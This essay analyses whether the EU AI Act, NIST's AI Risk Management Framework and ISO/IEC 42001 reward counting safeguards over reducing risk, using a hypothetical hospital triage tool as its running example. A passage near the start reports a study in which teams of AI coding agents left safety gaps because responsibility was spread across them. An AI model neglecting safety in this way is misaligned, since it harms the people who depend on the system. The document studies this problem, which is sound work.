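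Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety specification. A regulator who counted safeguards would give more credit for eight reviewers than for one safety lead and a specification.

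The result was less clear in a second task, recommending news articles, where the gaps were 3 to 17 points and diffused responsibility explained less of them. All five models were Anthropic's, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts.

### Time and attention

Safety researchers use the term *safety clutter* for procedures, documents and meetings that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), an article from the Australian safety institute AIHS, describes how clutter builds up on building sites. After a serious accident, companies often apply a new requirement far beyond the situation that caused it. Requirements are easier to add than to remove, so some practices continue by habit long after the work has changed.

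Clutter can increase risk because the people who deal with it have limited time. Suppose the triage tool produces 40 alerts per shift, one in five of them genuine, and a nurse has time to investigate 20. She finds about four patients in danger. A new safeguard then adds 40 alerts, one in 20 of them genuine. If the nurse can't tell the two types apart, she will investigate about ten of each and find only two or three patients in danger, even though the new safeguard detects real errors.

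RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* cautions that removing clutter without evidence is also risky, because a procedure that looks useless may have an unnoticed effect. The project asked people in the construction industry for their views, which is a reasonable way to learn where clutter comes from but not how many injuries it causes.

### Feeling protected

People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which is called *risk compensation*. A doctor might read a patient's notes less carefully because the software has already checked them. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much of the benefit of seat belts is lost because drivers take less care.

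Sagan included a version of this, "overcompensation", among his reasons why extra guards might backfire. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for Sagan's other two mechanisms, shared failure and shirking, but not for overcompensation. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it can't settle how real people behave.

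Risk compensation would have to be large to cancel out a good safeguard. If a safeguard prevents 60% of harms, careless behaviour would have to make dangerous situations two and a half times as common to cancel the benefit to patients. For a safeguard that prevents 5% of harms, an increase of just over 5% would be enough. Risk compensation is therefore a stronger objection to long lists of weak safeguards than to a few effective ones.

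### Human oversight as a safeguard

These problems are most likely to occur together in human oversight, which the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The overseer may depend on the same information as the machine, assume the machine is right, and have too little time to check.

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains when the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts a person as a protective layer. The person must be able to detect the danger, work out what to do and do it. The regulator would not count an operator who relied on the same sensor as the control system, used another layer's equipment to act, or had other demands on their time.

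A triage nurse would fail at least two of those tests if she worked in a crowded waiting room and read the tool's ranking on a screen next to the vital signs that produced it. She may still catch many errors, but under the rule the provider can't claim a reduction in risk without showing that she does. Her check would count as more independent if she examined the patient and recorded her own ranking before seeing the tool's.

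How much a nurse reduces the risk from an AI triage tool also depends on which rankings she can change and how often she examines the patient. Suppose the tool ranks 10% of critically ill patients as "not urgent", and a nurse working alone would make the same mistake with 10%, independently of the tool's errors. If every "not urgent" ranking needs her agreement and she always examines the patient, only 1% of critically ill patients end up at the back of the queue. If she approves 70% of those rankings without examining the patient, 7.3% do.

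Now suppose she can move patients in either direction, and her judgement replaces the tool's whenever she examines someone. If she picks patients at random, 10% of the critically ill are still ranked too low, however many she examines, because she wrongly moves down as many as she rescues. To improve on the tool, she has to be more accurate than it is or know when to doubt it. A hospital could describe all of these arrangements as human oversight. (A patient may also have a claim to a person's judgement whatever it does to the error rate, but that is a question of rights.)

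Providers can tell which arrangement they have by measuring how many known errors the nurses catch. Bridges and colleagues say that most companies they deal with test their equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. Bridges and colleagues also allow an analyst to count each work group only once per scenario, so a second nurse on the same shift would earn no extra credit.

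According to Chambers, before the Buncefield explosion, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to catch mistakes. After the explosion, sites kept the operators and added an electromechanical layer as the last line of protection.

### When extra safeguards are worth having

That addition made sense because the new layer could work when the operators failed. Independent layers can greatly reduce risk. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

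Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and tentatively concluded that many of their possible causes of failure overlap. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't give a value for β. But they also conclude that adding a less reliable technique can be more useful than adding a better one if it fails in different circumstances from those already in use. In the earlier example, two checks of the same type let through 2.64% of errors. Replacing the second with an unrelated check that missed 20% of errors, twice as many, would reduce the total to 2%.

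Redundancy is also sensible when nobody knows how well a safeguard works, which is common with new AI systems. Suppose a check has a 50% chance of catching no errors and a 50% chance of missing only 10% of them. On average it will miss 55%. Adding a second check with the same odds but unrelated weaknesses reduces the expected figure to about 30%, a fall of 25 percentage points, compared with 9 points when both checks are known to miss 10%. The case for the second check is strongest before anyone has tested either one, provided that it does little harm. If tests later show that one of them catches nothing, the provider can remove it without making any patient less safe, although this will lower the provider's safeguard count.

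## What the EU AI Act rewards

The EU AI Act combines outcome-based, prescriptive and management-based rules, and none of them rewards a provider for the number of safeguards it has. Article 9 comes closest to an outcome-based rule, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the system's risk to an acceptable level. Articles 10 to 15 prescribe particular safeguards, such as logs and human oversight. Article 17 is management-based and requires the provider to run a quality management system with written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. Whether the Act rewards box-ticking therefore depends on which of these rules will matter most when compliance is checked.

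Under the European Parliament's timeline, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as triage, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. Many systems already on sale are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore keep an old, dangerous tool outside the high-risk rules by leaving it unchanged, but bring it under them by adding a much better safeguard.

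### Acceptable risk in Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text, which the July 2026 amendment did not change. The provider must maintain a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse approving every ranking without reading it. It must also update the estimates with data from the hospitals and adopt measures against the risks. After those measures, the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

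Article 9 is close to what supporters of net risk reduction want. The low blood pressure alarm is part of the triage tool, so its false alarms are part of the tool's risk. A provider that follows Article 9 honestly has to count the patients those false alarms harm as well as those the alarm saves.

However, Article 9 concerns only the risk that remains, so it would favour tool C, the safest of the three triage tools, over tool B, whose safeguards reduced its risk the most. It doesn't require the provider to compare the tool with a baseline of doctors working alone, and it doesn't mention the tool's benefits. Tool B could fail as too dangerous with 45 harms in 10,000, although the doctors would cause 60, and tool A could pass with 90. The result depends on the acceptance criterion, which the article doesn't supply. The provider makes the judgement first, and for most systems no outsider reviews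 it before sale.

Before the sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A threshold for the triage tool might be that it ranks no more than 3% of critically ill patients too low, although proving this takes enough test cases. The provider can't set the threshold after seeing the results, but it can still choose a lenient one, such as 15% instead of 3%.

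Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system to find the most suitable safeguards. The provider can hardly do this without comparing the tool's errors with the alarm on and off, which would show whether the alarm helps. If inspectors enforced this duty, Article 9 would discourage useless safeguards by itself.

Less helpfully, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit makes sense for risks outside the provider's control, such as a hospital's shortage of nurses. Read literally, it also excludes any risk that nobody knows how to reduce, such as the software missing a rare disease, and this could be the largest risk left. The better reading is probably that such a risk still counts towards the overall residual risk, since that phrase refers to the whole system, but the text supports either reading.

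The article also doesn't mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had objected to the phrase "as far as possible" in the first draft. The final text requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible". This only partly meets the objection, because a feature can be technically feasible and still cost more than any hospital would pay. Elsewhere the article refers to an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements, which a provider could cite to defend a decision to stop reducing risk.

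The same sentence requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements interact. For example, a longer explanation on the screen may serve one requirement by helping a nurse understand a ranking, but undermine another by taking time she needs to examine the patient. The sentence does not mention common-cause failures, which a provider would have to discover through its general risk analysis.

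### Safeguards required at every level of risk

*Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes several areas in which providers must have safeguards. These areas correspond to Articles 10 to 15, which also require documentation.

| Article | What the provider must supply | For the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Relevant, representative and largely error-free data | Past cases that resemble the hospitals' patients |
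| 11 | Technical documentation | A file on the design, the tests and the risks |
| 12 | Automatic logs | A record of each ranking |
| 13 | Instructions that state accuracy and known limits | The error rate, and the patients it ranks badly |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system | A way for the nurse to reject a ranking |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Sensible behaviour when a reading is missing |

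A tool that harmed one patient in a million would still need everything in the table. Risk affects only how much the provider must do. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and Article 8 requires providers to take their risk management into account when they meet the other requirements. A safer triage tool might justify lighter supervision by nurses, but it would still need some.

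Article 6 exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares work for a human assessment. This is potentially the Act's largest reward for low risk, since the high-risk requirements no longer apply. However, the exemption depends on the system's task, and a low measured error rate does not qualify a system for it. Systems that profile individuals can never qualify. A triage tool that evaluates each patient's health would almost certainly stay in the high-risk class however few people it harmed.

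Under EU product law, the requirements in these articles are supposed to describe results. The draft European standard *prEN 18286* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) defines an "essential requirement" as one that sets a result to attain or a hazard to deal with and leaves the technical solution open. Article 15 fits this definition fairly well, but Article 12 fits it badly because it requires automatic logging, which is a technical solution.

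Article 14 specifies the number of human checks for one use. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two trained people have confirmed it separately. Requiring separate confirmation shows some concern for independence, but two people who examine the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, and the rule doesn't require anyone to measure how many false matches the pair catches.

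Some of these requirements are defensible because they make it possible to measure risk. Without logs, a hospital could not work out which deaths followed a wrong ranking, and nobody could estimate the tool's risk in use. Documentation and stated error rates are necessary for the same reason. A simple calculation of risk prevented would give logs no credit, because writing a log does not itself prevent harm, but a regulator that wanted to reward net risk reduction would still have to require most of what Articles 11 to 13 require. The case against fixed safeguards is stronger for Article 14, because human oversight can take a lot of time and, as the triage calculations showed, may not reduce errors at all.

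### Who examines the evidence

*Conformity assessment* is how a provider shows, before the sale, that its system meets the requirements. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems do this without any outside party, following the procedure in *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

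Biometric systems, such as face recognition, sometimes need an outside assessment under Annex VII. A *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work, reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to carry out suitable tests itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) treats monitoring after the sale as a continuing requirement in addition to either procedure.

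A biometric provider that has fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements may choose the internal procedure and avoid an outside check by a notified body. The Act thus rewards the provider for following a standard, regardless of measured risk. A company whose face recognition made half as many errors, but which used its own methods, would still have to pay for a notified body.

The triage tool would probably also be subject to medical device rules, because EU law usually treats software that informs decisions about treatment as a medical device. Most such software must be assessed by a notified body, and Article 43 makes the AI Act's requirements part of that assessment. The EU's 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit an AI Act duty for such products where the other law protects people at least as well. This is a sensible way to remove duplicate safeguards, but the Commission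 only has to compare two sets of legal requirements and does not need to measure anyone's risk.

### What following a standard proves

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. This *presumption of conformity* matters because the Act's wording is general. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, and a provider would rather follow a detailed standard than argue with an authority about what that means.

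The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that this standard, on quality management systems, was out, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. (The Parliament's timeline gives October as the date of publication, which seems to mean the citation.)

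EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation. Its October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001, by contrast, also counts customers' expectations. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the standard must include procedures for design control, testing, data management, incident reports and the risk management that Article 9 requires. According to Smith, the standard can't let providers simply pick from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

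A company could follow EN 18286 faithfully and still make a bad triage tool if it misjudged how much risk was acceptable. The scope of the presumption is also unclear. Smith expected it to cover Article 17, whereas the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the product. On either reading, a good management system does not show that the product's risk is acceptable.

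The more relevant standard for this question, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is still a draft. It covers Article 9, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, invited public comments on it until 11 November 2026. The draft is about harm to people and excludes risks to the organisation itself. "Risk management" often means something else. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes ISO 31000, a general standard, which defines it as directing and controlling an organisation with regard to risk. A company that managed only the risks to itself would try to avoid a lawsuit from a patient's family, but might ignore a death that no family would trace to the software.

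The draft requires providers to set criteria for the residual risk from each hazard and separate criteria for the overall residual risk. VDE explains that a provider whose overall residual risk is unacceptable may not put the system on the market. VDE also describes the order in which the standard ranks safeguards, with safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training. (It says that Article 9 itself sets no such order, but this seems too strong, since the article reserves protective measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.)

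The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A general standard could hardly set them, because no single level would suit triage software, exam marking and border control. The quoted sentence also comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and device makers have chosen their own criteria for years. But a notified body usually reviews a device maker's criteria and can object to them, whereas under Annex VI the AI provider checks its own criteria.

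ISO 14971 also requires a device maker, after choosing its safeguards, to review whether they introduce new hazards or change the risks it had already estimated. In this review, the maker of the triage alarm would find the harm from false alarms. The headings in the draft's chapter on risk control mostly follow those in ISO 14971, covering the implementation of safeguards, the evaluation of residual risk and the completeness of risk control. But the draft has no heading for risks arising from safeguards or for weighing risks against benefits.

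The duty could be part of another clause even if no heading names it, and a careful evaluation of overall residual risk would pick up the new harms anyway. But this evaluation is the hardest step and the easiest to do vaguely. A separate clause would require the provider to consider each safeguard individually, and the committee could add one before the standard is final.

Much therefore depends on the committee that writes the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU officials attend the committee's meetings but do not help draft the standards, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that judgements about acceptable risk need public legitimacy, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of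 EU standards for AI* (2026), asked for more openness about how these standards are developed. Openness would help, but if the standard lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, companies will still make the most important judgement internally.

### Two providers under the Act

Suppose tool A, with twelve weak safeguards, harms twice as many patients as tool B, with three strong ones. Suppose also that neither is a medical device, so each provider assesses its own tool. Tool A's safeguards include a log and a screen on which nurses can overrule the software, while tool B has neither.

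| What the provider must show | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Already present | Must add the log and the screen |
| Quality management system | Written procedures | Written procedures |
| Tests against a threshold set in advance | Passes its own limit of 100 harms | Passes its own limit of 50 harms |
| Acceptable overall residual risk | Its own judgement | Its own judgement |

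Before the sale, the Act reveals only one difference between the tools, and it counts against the safer one, tool B. Its provider can't lawfully sell it without adding the log and the screen. These additions may well be worthwhile, particularly the log, but tool A's provider faces no comparable obstacle.

If the engineers of a hospital triage tool tested its safeguards properly, they would be the first to notice that the safeguards prevent 30 harms but create 20. A hospital might notice next, because the instructions have to state the tool's accuracy. But a buyer couldn't compare two tools if one provider reported the percentage of all patients ranked correctly and the other reported the percentage of critically ill patients ranked too low. A national authority could ask for the technical documentation at any time, but Reed and colleagues observe that the authority can confirm that tests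 took place without judging how good they were.

An authority's one useful argument against tool A would be that, under the draft of prEN 18228, providers should consider the "state of the art" when they decide whether a system is suitable for sale. With tool B on the market at 45 harms, a limit of 100 looks very hard to justify. But the draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which may be well short of what the best product achieves. The authority would also need to know tool B's results, and tool B's provider has no duty to publish them in a comparable form.

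If the tools were medical devices, a notified body would review both files. It would probably question a limit of 100 harms when the doctors harm 60, because device law requires a maker to weigh risks against benefits. The charge of box-ticking is thus wrong about Article 9, which requires the right judgement, but it would largely hold for the Act's treatment of these two tools if only the provider examined that judgement before the sale.

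### Results after the sale

Results matter more under the Act once a system is in use. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, within 10 days for a death and normally within 15 days for other serious harm. More importantly, under Article 82, if an authority finds that a system complies with every requirement but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the provider to remove the risk. When setting a fine for a breach, an authority must also consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage they suffered.

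These powers depend on somebody noticing the harm. In a hospital with 10,000 emergency patients a year, tool A would harm somebody about every four days, while the doctors alone would harm somebody about every six. No single case would prove that the tool was to blame. The incident rules work much better for sudden, obvious failures than for a product that makes a common type of mistake somewhat more frequent.

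The 2026 amendment contains a clearer test of results in a different part of the Act. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers image generators with other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amendment lists possible safeguards, including filters, refusal training and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

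A company can't pass this test just by showing that it has a filter, because an authority can enter prompts and see what comes out. "Sufficiently" is vague, and for a general-purpose generator the test applies only where the banned images are a foreseeable outcome. But the provision shows that EU legislators can name useful safeguards and require evidence that they work. Requiring such evidence is easier here than in triage, because a banned image is usually recognisable on sight, while a wrong ranking may take weeks to discover.

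### Acceptance criteria for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, follow separate rules. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which roughly means harms on a very large scale, such as help with a biological attack. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a provider can do this. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but providers that follow it are not presumed to comply with the Act.

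The Code is more explicit than Article 9 about the decision to go ahead. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin, and it may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company still chooses the tiers, as a triage provider chooses its thresholds, but it must send its reasoning about each model to the Commission's AI Office, so somebody outside the company reads it. This outside review is feasible for a small number of very large developers, but would be much harder to extend to every provider of a high-risk system.

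Other parts of the Code are about how companies are organised. Commitment 8 covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and its Measure 8.1 requires companies to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment and turns Measure 8.1 into a detailed checklist.

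A checklist suits that measure better than it would suit the acceptance criteria. Whether a named person is responsible for a risk has a yes-or-no answer, which testing the model cannot provide. Responsibility can also affect safety, as it did in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI coders. But a company could hand out four job titles and change nothing else. Measure 8.2 of the Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report provides no checklist for Measure 8.3, which requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture, and it would be difficult to write one.

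## What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 reward

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are both voluntary. Neither can keep a dangerous triage tool off the market, and companies follow them because they find them useful or because someone else gives them a reason to. Companies may therefore be rewarded for something quite different from what the documents recommend. The NIST framework calls for evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable, despite its reputation as a paperwork exercise. But a customer or regulator who favours companies that follow it can check that the paperwork exists much more easily than that the risk is tolerable.

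### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* applies to the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. Under Govern, the company that makes the triage tool would assign responsibility for its risks, train its staff and plan for failures in software it buys. Under *Map*, it would describe the tool's purpose and users, and estimate the likelihood and size of each good or bad effect. *Measure* covers testing the tool in conditions like those of an emergency department and monitoring it once hospitals use it. Under *Manage*, the company decides whether to go ahead, which risks to deal with first and what to do about them.

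NIST divides each function into short statements called subcategories. In NIST's table comparing the framework with ISO/IEC 42001, 15 of the 18 subcategories in Map and 15 of the 22 in Measure mention documentation.

Some subcategories go further. Measure 1.2 calls for the company to assess regularly whether its existing safeguards work, which would give the maker of tool A a reason to discover that its twelve safeguards create two harms for every three they prevent. Manage 2.1 brings in "viable non-AI alternative systems", which for triage could mean doctors working without the tool. That is close to the shared baseline, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act has nothing like it. (Manage 2.1 is mainly about the resources a company needs to manage risk, though, so a company could treat it as a budgeting matter.)

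### A tolerance that the company sets

Measure 2.6 comes closest to an outcome-based rule. Before a system goes into use, the company should demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". This acceptance criterion applies to the product as well as to the company's procedures.

However, Map 1.5 lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. If tool A's maker tolerates 100 harms per 10,000 patients, tool A passes with 90. If tool B's maker tolerates only 40, tool B fails with 45, although it harms half as many people. A provider also makes the first judgement under the EU AI Act, but an authority can dispute it later, whereas nobody enforces the NIST framework.

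A high risk tolerance can also reduce the work a company has to do. Govern 1.3 ties the level of risk management to the organisation's tolerance, and under Measure 1.3 the company consults outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This is reasonable if a company spends more effort on a triage tool than on a program that sorts its email. But it also means that a company that is careless about patients has a lower standard to meet and less risk management to do.

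Manage 1.4 of the framework causes a different problem by defining residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose that unnoticed low blood pressure would harm 40 patients and an alarm cuts this to 15, while rare diseases harm another 30 and have no safeguard. The residual risk is 45 harms. Read literally, NIST's definition gives 30, because the company has mitigated the blood pressure risk and can leave out the 15 harms that remain. A company could then bring its residual risk to zero by attaching a weak safeguard to every hazard, so the definition would reward the behaviour that critics of counting safeguards complain about. NIST is very unlikely to have intended this reading, which makes little sense of Measure 2.6, but the revision now under way would be a good opportunity to fix the wording.

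Manage 1.4 also covers residual risks only to those who acquire the system and those who use it. For the triage tool, these are the hospital and the nurse, not the patient. A company that followed only this subcategory could document its residual risks without mentioning patients. Other subcategories cover effects on individuals and communities, so a company that followed the whole framework would still consider patients.

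The company can easily put its own losses ahead of harm to patients. Under Manage 1.3, it can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. A company that buys insurance against lawsuits has transferred a risk, but its patients are just as likely to be harmed as before. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a separate draft on technology risk, which promotes expressing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. Suppose a data breach would cost the triage company $2 million, and the lawsuits over ten deaths would cost it $1 million. Executives who looked only at the money would deal with the breach first.

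### A revision in progress

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and that version is still current. In August 2026 NIST's website listed a revision as in progress, but no replacement appears to have followed by early December. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes could narrow the range of harms that companies consider, which now includes the environmental impact of training AI models (Measure 2.12). But the instruction doesn't address who sets the risk tolerance, so a revision that made only those changes would leave the framework's main weakness in place.

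The framework's name has not changed either, although the US government's vocabulary has. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order applies to agencies' websites, reports and policy documents, but doesn't change the legal definition of AI or require anyone to rewrite existing documents. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. A revised version would be a new document, so it may well get a new title. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported on 6 December that some agencies still use "AI".

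In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile to the framework. It proposes actions for the particular risks of systems that produce text or images, and companies can choose the ones that fit their goals. In April 2026 NIST outlined another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure. Both give companies more specific advice, which is useful to engineers who want ideas but also to anyone who wants a longer checklist.

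### The 38 safeguards of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-based standard. Its main clauses follow a cycle in which the company decides which AI work its management system covers, assesses the risks, chooses how to treat them, gives staff the resources and training they need, monitors the results, audits itself and makes improvements. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and review how the management system is working. The triage company might begin the cycle worried about missed heart attacks and end it a year later with a meeting where managers review how many the tool missed.

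The standard also includes a reference list of 38 safeguards. The table groups them by subject, using the titles in NIST's comparison, which was based on the final draft of the standard. The examples are invented.

| Subject | Safeguards | Example for the triage tool's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written AI policy with a date for its next review |
| Roles | 2 | A named person responsible for the tool |
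| Resources | 5 | A list of the data, software and staff the tool depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | An assessment of how wrong rankings affect patients |
| Development and operation | 9 | Test results, and logs of the tool's rankings |
| Data | 5 | A record of which hospitals supplied the past cases |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions, and a way to tell hospitals about incidents |
| Use | 3 | A statement of what the tool is for |
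| Suppliers and customers | 3 | A contract that divides responsibility with the hospital |

None of the 38 titles contains the word "risk". The main clauses already require a risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks, and the safeguards are the means of carrying out that plan. The titles show that most of the safeguards are documents, procedures or assignments of responsibility. The list doesn't include an alarm for low blood pressure or a second sensor, so a reader can learn little from it about whether the tool has the protections that would save the most patients.

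ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose which safeguards to adopt from its list, as Smith observed, so the criticism that such standards reward accumulating safeguards is weak here. A company that builds everything itself may not need a safeguard about suppliers, and adopting one anyway doesn't improve its certification. In this respect the standard is more flexible than the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logs in every high-risk system. But this flexibility also lets a company leave out a safeguard that would have helped, so much depends on how honest its risk assessment is.

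### Auditing the triage tool's tests

"AI system verification and validation" is the safeguard most likely to reveal a tool's actual risk. It roughly means checking that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. If an audit of this safeguard doesn't require the company to show an effect on risk, audits of the other safeguards probably don't either.

Suppose the maker of tool A wrote a specification requiring the tool to rank at least 85% of critically ill patients high enough. The company tested it on 2,000 past cases of critical illness, and the tool ranked 87% of them high enough. If an auditor asked for the specification, the test plan, the results and proof that someone reviewed the failures before release, the company could provide all four. A thorough auditor might also ask why every case came from a single hospital, and the company would have to find more cases or defend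 its choice.

This is worthwhile, because a company that had never tested its tool would have nothing to show. But the evidence establishes only that the company tested the tool and met its own target. The company ran the test once, with the alarm on, so the results can't show whether the alarm prevents more harm than it causes. They also don't establish that missing 13% of critically ill patients is acceptable. If tool B caught 97%, its maker would pass the same audit and get the same certificate.

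The auditor could reasonably reply that judging the tool is someone else's job, since ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems. The certificate is meant to show a hospital that the company has a working process for finding and correcting problems. It misleads only if the hospital takes it as proof that the tool is safe.

For some risks, evidence about the process may be more useful than a test result. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to the institute, the proof supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. If attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate a system, last year's test is a poor guide to this year's risk, and auditors have good reason to check whether the company is still looking for new attacks. The argument is weaker for triage errors, because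 medical conditions such as heart attacks don't adapt to the software.

### Converting one list into another

A company that must satisfy several frameworks wants to use the same evidence for all of them. Mapping tables help by listing the corresponding parts of different frameworks. NIST's table shows each subcategory of its framework beside the related clauses and safeguards in ISO/IEC 42001.

Two provisions can cover the same subject while one demands far more than the other. Under Measure 2.6, a company should demonstrate that its residual risk is within its tolerance. The table matches this measure to the ISO provisions on event logs, monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. A company could meet all of these provisions and still exceed its tolerance. Tool A's maker could enter a log, a monitoring plan, a test report and a risk assessment beside Measure 2.6 without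 ever comparing 90 harms with any limit.

A company can also document human oversight without showing that it works. Map 3.5 calls for a company to define, assess and document its oversight processes. The ISO provisions listed beside it concern development processes, technical documentation and information for users. An assessor could learn from this material how nurses are supposed to correct the tool's rankings, but would need to see a test of the nurses to know how many wrong rankings they catch.

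One piece of evidence can also count many times. The safeguard on assessing a system's impact on individuals appears beside at least 16 NIST subcategories, in all four functions. A company with one such assessment could therefore mark 16 items as covered, or partly covered. If the assessment overlooked patients with a rare heart condition, all 16 would have the same gap, much as a common-cause failure affects several safeguards at once. A score such as "95% of subcategories covered" would hide that gap.

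The table contains minor errors. It gives one ISO safeguard the title "AI policy" in most places and "Customers" in another, and it lists the same NIST subcategory twice. NIST doesn't present the table as a way to measure compliance, and a sensible reader would use it to find related material and then read both texts. But a compliance team with a deadline has an obvious reason to read only the table, particularly if the person receiving the team's answers will do the same.

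### What customers, examiners and courts reward

Hospitals and other buyers often can't test a product themselves, so they may send the seller a questionnaire. If a hospital asks whether a company follows the NIST framework and has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the makers of tools A and B can both truthfully answer yes. The maker of tool C, which harms the fewest patients, might be a small firm that has never paid for an audit, so it would have to answer no. The hospital would then exclude tool C without looking at any test results.

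Butler, a deputy chief information security officer at a health company, writes in *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room* that every conversation about AI governance starts with which framework to adopt, while problems build up in the systems already in use. Butler writes that human oversight has become "a design claim more than a control", and that it means something only if the overseer can catch the errors. Butler also thinks companies are finally moving from checking boxes to asking what they are exposed to. This is one person's impression, and the exposure is mostly that of the business, so the change may help patients less than it sounds. Still, Butler would include the effect on customers in that exposure, and a checklist may leave it out entirely.

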